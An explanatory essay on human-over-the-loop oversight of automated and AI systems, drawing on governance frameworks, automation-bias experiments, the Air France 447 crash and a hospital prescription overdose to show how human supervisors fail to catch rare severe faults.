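# Human-over-the-loop oversight of AI systems that run mature, well-tested processes

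## In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

In human-over-the-loop oversight, an automated system, often an AI system, runs a process by default while people supervise it and step in when something goes wrong. In human-in-the-loop control, by contrast, the process cannot produce its result until a person acts, usually by approving it. Autopilots fly airliners and algorithms trade shares under over-the-loop oversight, and organisations have begun to apply it to AI systems that drive taxis, renew prescriptions and write software. The appeal is mostly scale, since nobody has time to approve a million decisions one by one. But when a process nearly always works, its supervisors get almost no practice at catching its rare faults, which may be severe.

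The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures something, a controller decides how to respond and an actuator carries out the response, in a repeating cycle. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of these labels, refers to a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues in which the human was a working part of that cycle. The phrase has since picked up other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three traditions: aviation, where the human is a user who must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's input is used for further training. So a pilot, an officer who authorises a strike and someone who labels photographs can all be "in the loop", though their jobs have little in common. *Humanwashing* argues that putting a human in, on or next to "the loop" tells a reader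 little about who controls what. That seems right when the label stands alone, so it helps to explain what a person can actually do under each one.

### One invoice under each arrangement

A company might use an AI system to pay its suppliers. The system reads each invoice, matches it to an order and a delivery note, and sends the money. Nearly all of these payments are routine. Very rarely, a fraudster gets hold of a genuine invoice and changes the bank details, and the company pays a large sum to the wrong account and never recovers it.

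With a human **in the loop**, a clerk has to approve each payment before it goes out. If the clerk goes on holiday and nobody covers, suppliers are paid late.

With humans **over the loop**, payments go out without anyone having to approve them, and people can supervise them in different ways. A clerk **on the loop** watches the day's payments on a screen and can stop any of them before the bank run at four o'clock. Under **exception-based oversight**, the clerk does other work until a rule, a monitor or the AI system itself flags a case, such as an invoice over $50,000 or a supplier with a new bank account. Handing such a case to a person is an **escalation**. Under **aggregate review**, a finance manager samples last month's payments, looks for trends in the logs and changes how the system runs next month, without intervening in individual payments.

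An organisation can combine these kinds of oversight. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), describe a hospital where a radiologist overrides individual wrong readings, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many of them, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. Interventions also differ in degree. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots, has separate settings for interrupting a machine and for taking it over. In the payments office, the clerk could interrupt the system by stopping the run, or take over by paying invoices by hand, though the clerk may no longer remember how to do that.

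The **overseer** is whoever supervises the process and has the authority to intervene. The overseer needs **corrective capacity**: the people, time, information and technical means, as well as the authority, to put a fault right before it does harm. A clerk who spots the fraud at five to four but can't halt the run or reach the bank lacks this capacity. A **safe fallback** is a state that the system can enter without human help and in which little harm can occur, which reduces the demands on the overseer. For example, a payment system can leave a doubtful invoice unpaid overnight, and a driverless car can park.

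### Singapore's matrix and its empty cell

A main policy source for the phrase "over the loop" is the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It describes three approaches to human involvement. With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations and nothing happens unless a person decides to act, as when a doctor uses AI to list possible diagnoses and then makes the final call. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can override it, as when a website recommends products. With a human over the loop, a person monitors the system, can take control when the model fails or encounters an unexpected situation, and can adjust its settings while it runs.

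PDPC treats "on the loop" as another name for "over the loop". Its example is satellite navigation, where the device offers several routes and the driver picks one, then can change the settings mid-trip if traffic builds up. The example is odd because the driver has to pick a route before the trip starts, which looks more like approval than supervision, and because a bad route adds only a few minutes.

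PDPC offers a two-by-two matrix to help organisations choose among the approaches, with the probability that a system's decision harms a person or organisation on one axis and the severity of that harm on the other. Its example is an online shop that recommends food to customers. The severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability depends on how good the system is, but PDPC concludes that the shop needs no human intervention either way. The example fills in the low-severity half of the matrix and leaves the high-severity half blank.

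The company illustrations don't fill the gap, because neither firm runs by default a process in which a failure would be rare and terrible. Grab, a ride-hailing firm that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life and took humans out of the loop. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks meet regulatory requirements, found that wrong recommendations could cost its users a lot and put humans in the loop. It reserved "over the loop" for tuning, where users choose whether the model should lean towards false alarms or misses.

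ASEAN (2024), the association of Southeast Asian states, reuses the matrix in its AI guide and adds risk tiers. It recommends a human in the loop where severity and probability are both high. For systems with high severity "and/or" high probability, it asks for careful evaluation and a high degree of human control, but doesn't specify whether the human should be in, on or over the loop.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
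|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | PDPC: no worked example. ASEAN: high human control, arrangement not named | PDPC: no worked example. ASEAN: in the loop |
| **Low severity** | PDPC: out of the loop. ASEAN: minimal human intervention | PDPC: out of the loop. ASEAN: high human control, arrangement not named |

Read literally, ASEAN's "and/or" leaves no cell for its medium tier, the only tier where it mentions supervisory control. How to treat the top-left cell, severe but improbable harm, therefore remains a matter of judgement. Unfortunately, autopilots and well-run payments systems both fall in that cell.

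PDPC does give that judgement some material. A footnote lists other factors: whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether human involvement is feasible at all. Approving each decision, it notes, would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems PDPC advises that a person should be able to assume control, with enough information from the system to decide sensibly, or that the system should shut down safely where human control is impossible. This amounts to asking for corrective capacity or a safe fallback, and it is probably the most useful sentence in the guide for anyone in the top-left cell. (Singapore has since added a separate framework for AI agents, as Computer Weekly reported.)

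The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a checklist prepared with Singapore's regulators, describes "over the loop" oversight in terms an engineer could implement. It recommends sending a result to staff for review when the model's statistical confidence falls below a set threshold, and alerting someone when incoming data drifts away from the training data. For safety-critical systems, it adds a graceful shutdown and a way to flag cases outside the range of the training data. It also notes that intervening can cause harm, and that halting a corporate customer's payroll can do more damage than halting one shopper's purchase.

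Human-over-the-loop oversight depends on the system flagging the right cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists two relevant assumptions as flawed. The first is that automated systems will stay within the conditions their designers expected. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The second is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a human. The EDPS points out that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on if nobody built a mechanism for it to defer. A forged invoice that looks perfect also won't lower the model's confidence.

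### A rival meaning of "over the loop"

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate two roles that PDPC combines. In their terms, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, while a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. They also describe how each kind of oversight, including approval of every decision, typically fails. People who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, people who monitor become less vigilant, and people who review aggregate performance find harm to individuals late. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) likewise uses "on the loop" for a person who watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes only on exceptions.

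A company that promises "human-over-the-loop oversight" of its payments might mean a clerk with a stop button at five to four, who can still save the money, or a monthly meeting, which cannot. PDPC's broad sense is more convenient as a general term, provided one also asks which kind of supervision is meant.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person's place in the loop by causal role instead of position. A person is in the loop, and works as a *gate*, if the process would not produce an output unless they acted. A person is on the loop, and works as a *switch*, if the process would produce an output without them but they can prevent, change or override the output or the process itself. (They use "on the loop" for everything PDPC would call "over the loop".) Their formal definitions use what they call the default chain of events, which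 unfolds when nobody outside the process intervenes. A gate is part of every chain that ends in an output, while a switch is part of no default chain but changes the result in at least one other chain.

This separates cases that look nearly identical. An older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts "executes if the human approves" at level 5 and "gives the human a limited time to veto" at level 6, which treats the second as slightly more automated. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind. The clerk's day in the payments office might feel the same under both, but if the clerk faints, the company that requires approval pays nobody, while the company that relies on a veto pays everybody, including the fraudster.

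Being a gate therefore doesn't make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux use that word only for a person who has been systematically prepared and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. A clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is causally necessary but isn't overseeing anything. They argue that a switch controlled by a capable person can protect people better than that kind of gate, contrary to the instinct (and some readings of European data-protection law) that a human in the decision chain is the stronger safeguard.

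Switches differ in when they can act, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings:

- **Synchronous**: the overseer can intervene before a particular output takes effect. The clerk with the stop button is one example. What counts is whether the money has gone, however many hours the clerk had.
- **Asynchronous**: the overseer reviews logs afterwards and changes future behaviour. The finance manager can tighten next month's rules but can't recall last month's transfer.
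- **Anticipatory**: someone sets limits before the system runs and revises them in the light of experience, for example a ceiling on any single payment.

(Their own borderline case for the synchronous mode is a batch of decisions that goes out only after review. By their definition that sounds like a gate. A batch that leaves at a fixed hour unless someone objects would fit better.)

One person can hold several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car changes lanes only after its driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate. It reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only influence it beforehand, through settings such as brake sensitivity. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which of the car's decisions is meant.

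Exception-based oversight doesn't fit this scheme neatly. If a flagged invoice waits until the clerk clears it, the clerk is a gate for that invoice but plays no part in the rest, and so is neither a gate nor a switch for the process as a whole. Baum and Laux allow for this, since their classification depends on how the process is divided, and the natural division is between flagged and unflagged invoices. This division exposes the weakness of exception-based oversight, because every fraud the rule missed is among the unflagged invoices, where nobody has a synchronous chance to stop it.

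### What "mature" and "well-tested" can mean

People usually justify replacing human approval with the power to intervene by saying that the system has proved itself. In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners broadly agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop supervision later. One of them, talking about the energy industry, hoped to build confidence and then "incrementally release the human". But confidence is an unreliable basis for that decision, because a year without failures will raise it even if the most feared fault occurs only once every ten years.

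It's more useful to break "mature" into things one could check.

A *stable task* is one where the job and the meaning of success stay the same from year to year. The system has to be stable too. PDPC warns that a model that keeps learning after deployment may behave unpredictably. Last year's record then only partly applies to the current model. A major update raises the same concern.

*Known inputs* means the cases coming in resemble the cases in testing. PDPC gives the example of a warehouse robot that may have learned to avoid white lab coats rather than people, because everyone in its tests wore one. PDPC suggests testing with varied surroundings and, where possible, using models that can recognise a new kind of input and flag it to a human. It also says that no model is perfectly robust.

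A *long record* means enough runs for a rare fault to have had a fair chance to appear. *Known failure types* means people have seen how the process breaks and can recognise the signs from the outside. A payments team that has dealt with swapped bank details will write a rule for them, but not for a fraud nobody has thought of.

A process can have some of these properties without the others. An AI system might have handled millions of invoices from domestic suppliers but be untested on invoices from foreign ones.

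### Counting the faults that get through

A small calculation ties these pieces together. Suppose a process runs N times, and a fraction f of the runs contains a severe fault. Let d be the chance that someone, or some monitor, notices a fault. Let c be the chance that a noticed fault gets corrected in time. The expected number of severe faults that nobody corrects is

**N × f × (1 − d × c)**

If the company makes a million payments and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there are 10 severe faults. With d = 0.9, people notice nine and miss one. With c = 0.8, they correct 7.2 of those nine in time, and the other 1.8 still do damage. In total, 2.8 of the 10 get through, and people had noticed nearly two thirds of those. Perfect detection alone would still leave two faults, compared with one if only correction were perfect.

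A process can also become more dangerous overall as volume grows, even if each run is as safe as before. At ten million payments, the same arrangement lets through 28 faults, and getting back to 2.8 would require raising d × c from 0.72 to 0.972.

If a person must approve each payment, the payment waits for the decision, so c is close to 1 and the result depends mainly on whether the approver notices a bad invoice. Approval therefore beats the arrangement above only if the approver catches more than 72% of the bad invoices. An attentive clerk might, but one who sees 99,999 good invoices for each bad one is especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking independently. At a minute each, a million approvals would also take nearly 17,000 hours, a year's work for roughly ten full-time clerks.

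Exception-based oversight saves most of those hours, but d is harder to raise than it looks because real faults are rare. A monitor that flags nine of the ten bad payments and 1% of the good ones would send the clerk about 10,000 flags, of which nine are real. So d is the chance that the monitor flags a fault multiplied by the chance that the person takes the flag seriously. Alert fatigue (the decline in attention when most warnings need no action) lowers the second.

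A clean record is limited evidence that f is low. If a process has completed n independent runs without a severe fault, we can say with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/n. Showing that f is below one in 100,000 therefore takes around 300,000 runs without a severe fault. There is even less evidence for d and c, because normal operation shows how overseers perform only when a fault occurs, which might be ten times in a million runs. An organisation that wants to know sooner has to plant test faults and hold drills.

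The formula has three limits. It counts faults without weighing their severity, so it treats 2.8 misdirected payments and 2.8 plane crashes as equal. It leaves out the harm of mistaken interventions, like the halted payroll. It also gives an average, which can mislead when faults arrive together. One faulty update could corrupt a thousand payments in a morning, and a clerk who easily handles one fraud a month could not stop them all.

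The term that causes the most trouble varies by setting. For airline pilots monitoring an autopilot and doctors facing hospital drug alerts, it is mostly d. For automated share trading it is c, because losses can pile up faster than people can act. For AI reading of breast-screening X-rays, it is both f and d. For driverless taxis that ask for remote help, much depends on c and on whether the car can stop safely by itself. AI renewal of prescriptions raises the question of how anyone can find out f, and coding agents make N so large that people stop reading what they approve.

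## Airline pilots monitoring an autopilot

For most of a flight, an airline crew is on the loop. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and both keep running until a pilot or a fault disconnects them. Automation has also replaced much of the thinking pilots used to do. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight management computer that holds the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each waypoint. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends a response to many of them.

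The pilots are left to check the computer's work. When it calculates a new point for starting the descent, the crew should verify that point with a rough calculation of their own. When it picks up a new course, they should check the course against the chart. They take over if an alert requires it, if one of their own checks reveals a discrepancy, or if the autopilot disconnects because it has lost data it needs. A slightly wrong course in mid-ocean may do no harm for many minutes, but the crew may have less than a minute to act if the aircraft is close to losing its lift.

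An airliner has no safe fallback either, because the crew cannot stop it in midair while they work out what has gone wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about process plants but drew some examples from cockpits. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, watch the system, and take over when it fails.

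Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators changed the output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. People also take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

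Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. And training can't teach operators what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which someone who has to take over in a hurry can't do.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. So an alarm has to monitor the process, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether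 they look acceptable overall.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

She recommended that operators practice at the controls during each shift or, failing that, on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to cover general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their manual days, which their successors wouldn't have. Invoice processing will face the same problem when the clerks who used to pay invoices by hand retire.

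### What people miss when automation is reliable

Bainbridge argues for these effects but doesn't measure their size. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured one of them in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how well they caught the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, in some conditions and switched between high and low every ten minutes in the others. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions when the reliability was constant than when it varied.

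This finding matters for mature processes because constant reliability is much of what makes them mature. The stable task and long clean record that seem to justify dropping approval also make people more likely to miss failures. The chance that someone notices a fault (d in the earlier formula) can therefore fall over time, even if the staff stay the same. An organisation that measures d in the first few months, while the system is still erratic and everyone is suspicious of it, will probably overestimate d for later years.

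Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when monitoring was people's only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. Complacency seems to set in only when people shift their attention to other tasks that visibly need it. This is encouraging for oversight by dedicated monitors, although half-hour sessions can't show how well they would do after six hours, or with one failure a year. It is less encouraging for exception-based oversight, where the overseer has other work by design.

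Bainbridge rejected the idea of artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A simulator can instead show pilots many failures without making the real autopilot less reliable.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an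 instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Followed a wrong instruction | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses across all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its reliability and still made mistakes by relying on it, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

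The aid raised overall accuracy by five points, so a manager judging by total accuracy would be right to install it. But it also concentrated people's misses on the events where the aid failed. If those events include the severe faults, disasters could become more common even though average accuracy improved.

The obvious remedies did little. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared one-person and two-person crews, added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some of them, and told others that they must verify every instruction. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias did cut errors of commission, from 3.84 of six under normal training to 2.59, but it didn't reduce omissions. (The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. They stood in for a copilot's other duties, and can't have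 helped anyone watch the gauges.)

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely warned pilots of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

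### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two copilots at the controls. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier.

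At 2:10:05, the speed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand, at high altitude and in some turbulence, without knowing how fast they were going.

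The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within seconds. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out the warning messages in what BEA calls a disorganised manner, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, and asked his colleague several times to descend. The left-hand speed display was correct again about half a minute after the disconnection, but by then the aircraft had lost about 50 knots in the climb.

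Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying kept raising it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was already falling at around 10,000 feet a minute.

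At about the same moment, the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the speed readings had become invalid again, although the stall was getting worse. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the pilot flying did so a little later, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA lists among the causes that the crew never connected the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, and never identified the stall. They noticed the loss of readings almost immediately, but did not recognise the more dangerous stall, which their own inputs had helped cause, despite nearly a minute of continuous warning. For the purposes of d, an alarm that sounds without either of two trained people understanding it counts as a miss.

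Lack of experience doesn't fully explain this. The two copilots had about 9,500 flying hours between them, and BEA's training records show that each had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, where the airspeed fault occurred.

### Which flying skills fade

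Casner and colleagues tested how automation affects pilots' skills. They put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

The sixteen pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make, turned off. When the pilots flew that way during arrival, they missed only one of 48 assigned courses, but they strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than the autopilot did.

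The pilots' thinking skills had declined more. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the sixteen completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. They could still tune the older navigation equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally tracks.

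The researchers then switched off the warnings from the alerting system and introduced faults. When the altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed indicator showed the same false speed, a fault much like the one on Air France 447, fifteen of the sixteen got close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning. Most then lowered the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done. Half of them set off the warning at least four times before they sorted the problem out, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better.

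A real crew would probably do better, because the copilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had agreed not to point anything out. The results reasonably represent how a pilot performs without help.

About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along with the automation. That's plausible, but a study of sixteen pilots is too small to confirm it, and perhaps weaker pilots' minds wander more to begin with.

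### One pilot during the cruise

An airline might ask why it needs two pilots in the cockpit during the cruise, when they have so little to do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of "extended minimum crew operations", in which both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, and one would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other rested. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research. Its final report, published in June 2025, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as normal ones, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

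The European regulator ruled out single-pilot airline operations because a lone pilot might fall ill, tire or become drowsy, and would have no one to cross-check their actions, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Today's cockpits can't adequately make up for this. As part of the project, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) assessed workload, situational awareness and decision making in simulator flights, both in normal conditions and with failures. The project also studied boredom, fatigue and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

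Sleep inertia matters because the resting pilot is the backup. The Air France captain returned in about 90 seconds, and the aircraft had already stalled. A pilot who had been asleep would first need to wake up fully and then work out what the flight was doing. Bainbridge's operators took 15 minutes or more to gain a comparable understanding.

The point about cross-checking is harder to reconcile with Skitka's second experiment, in which a second person made no difference. That result is limited evidence about airline crews, because her copilots were students busy with arithmetic, while airlines train crews to check each other. A second pilot also helps in ways unrelated to automation bias, most obviously by taking over if the first one collapses.

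Failing to demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two doesn't show that one pilot is dangerous. But EASA has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, which seems right when the potential harm is severe and two-pilot crews already work well. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA would reconsider the idea once manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic safety backup.

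### What the safety record rests on

Automated airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. Fatal crashes are very rare for the number of flights, and they became much rarer over the decades in which cockpit automation spread. According to Skitka's report, the industry and its regulators pushed for automation because human error contributed to many accidents. Crash investigations and experiments with planted faults leave out the flights on which the autopilot kept a tired crew from making a mistake. In Skitka's own experiment, students did better overall with the aid than without it.

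But this record also depends on the people and procedures around the autopilot, and their effects are hard to separate from the autopilot's. Airlines pay for a second pilot, for procedures that make the crew check the computer's work, and for a lot of practice. BEA's file on the captain of Air France 447 lists eight training sessions and checks between March 2008 and April 2009, several of them in a simulator or on a line flight. When something goes wrong, investigators publish what they find, which is how the industry builds up the list of known failure types that a mature process needs. After that crash, BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, covering training, simulators and cockpit design among other things.

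A company that cites the autopilot as a precedent for putting one clerk in charge of an AI payments system has usually copied the automation without the safeguards that surround it in aviation.

### Automation bias with modern AI

Most of these experiments are decades old and used simple aids. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti review 35 peer-reviewed studies and treat over-reliance on automated recommendations as a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration. They also say that research on workplaces using modern AI remains limited. The available evidence is consistent with the cockpit studies. Radiologists at every level of experience read breast X-rays less accurately when an AI system suggests a wrong answer, and endoscopists may lose some unaided skill after working with AI. The bias does seem to carry over, but Skitka's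 figures of 41% and 65% are not a reliable guide to its size in other work, such as a lawyer checking a contract summary.

There's some reason to expect people overseeing AI systems to do worse than the participants in these studies. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at gauges that were always right. Someone reviewing an AI system's summary of a long file can check it only by reading the file, which is the work the system was meant to save. As AI systems improve, their users' situation also becomes more like the constant-reliability condition in Parasuraman's experiment. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands, including the occasional dangerous one, is already close to that condition, because the agent is nearly always right and the programmer has plenty of other work to do.

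## Safety alerts for prescriptions in hospitals

Hospitals have used exception-based oversight for decades to catch dangerous prescriptions. When a doctor enters a drug and dose, software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and kidney function. An order that breaks no rule goes to the pharmacy without a warning. Otherwise, an alert appears and a person decides what to do. Most alerts are **soft blocks**, which the user can override, often with a click. A **hard block** stops the order with no option to override.

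An alert usually goes first to the doctor who wrote the order and presumably thought it was fine. A pharmacist may then get a similar alert.

Computerised ordering has markedly reduced prescribing errors, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website. Much of the gain comes from standard doses and eliminating bad handwriting, while the safety alerts are "only modestly effective at best".

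### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the UCSF Benioff Children's Hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy. He was due a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening but got 38.5 times that amount, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, sat in on the hospital's inquiry and persuaded its managers to let him publish the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*, so outsiders know far more about this error than about most.

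Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* describes a prescribing error that began when a doctor didn't realise that the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The right dose for the patient, a boy, was one 160 mg pill. The doctor ordered 160 mg per kilogram, which came to one pill for every kilogram the boy weighed.

The software detected the overdose and alerted the doctor, who dismissed the alert. PSNet reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The software then alerted the pharmacist, who also dismissed it. In a typical month, UCSF's doctors got 30,000 of these pop-ups and its pharmacists got 160,000. The system also couldn't distinguish a grave error from a trivial one (Seegert, 2015, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*), so this alert didn't stand out.

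A robot then packed the pills into sealed, barcoded packets. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a surgeon who blogs under that name, argues in *The downsides of automating health care* that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills would probably have questioned the order. If so, the hospital had automated a dull job that also served as a safety check.

A nurse covering an unfamiliar ward was the last person who could stop the overdose. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes what she did. The dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. So she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was on some kind of research programme, and gave him the pills, which he swallowed. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber,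 2015) reports that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The barcode scan worked as designed. It compares the packet with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but if the order is wrong, the scan will confirm the error. The nurse took the scan as evidence that the dose was right. She also assumed that an order that had reached her must have passed through a robust safety system, as Wachter explained in Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015). Her assumption was reasonable, but two of the earlier checks had failed and the robot wasn't checking the dose.

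If a hospital has four independent checks that each miss one bad order in ten, only one bad order in 10,000 gets past all four. If the last three checks merely confirm whatever the first let through, the hospital still misses one in ten, but the staff feel safer because there are four checks.

In the earlier formula, the software's part of d worked, and the human part failed twice. The nurse could still have corrected the fault by refusing to give the pills. But Seegert reports from a talk by Wachter that staff are under pressure to keep up, and some fear looking incompetent if they question an order. Wachter wants hospitals to have a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone can halt a process they doubt without being punished.

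### How often clinicians override alerts

The UCSF doctor and pharmacist overrode their alerts, as clinicians usually do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Newer figures are no lower. In 2023, staff using one hospital record system overrode 98% of its 850,672 medication alerts, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found an override rate of 95% at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

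A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless, because the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor may have information the software lacks. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. Studies of overrides are therefore useful only when reviewers checked the patients' charts and judged whether each override was justified.

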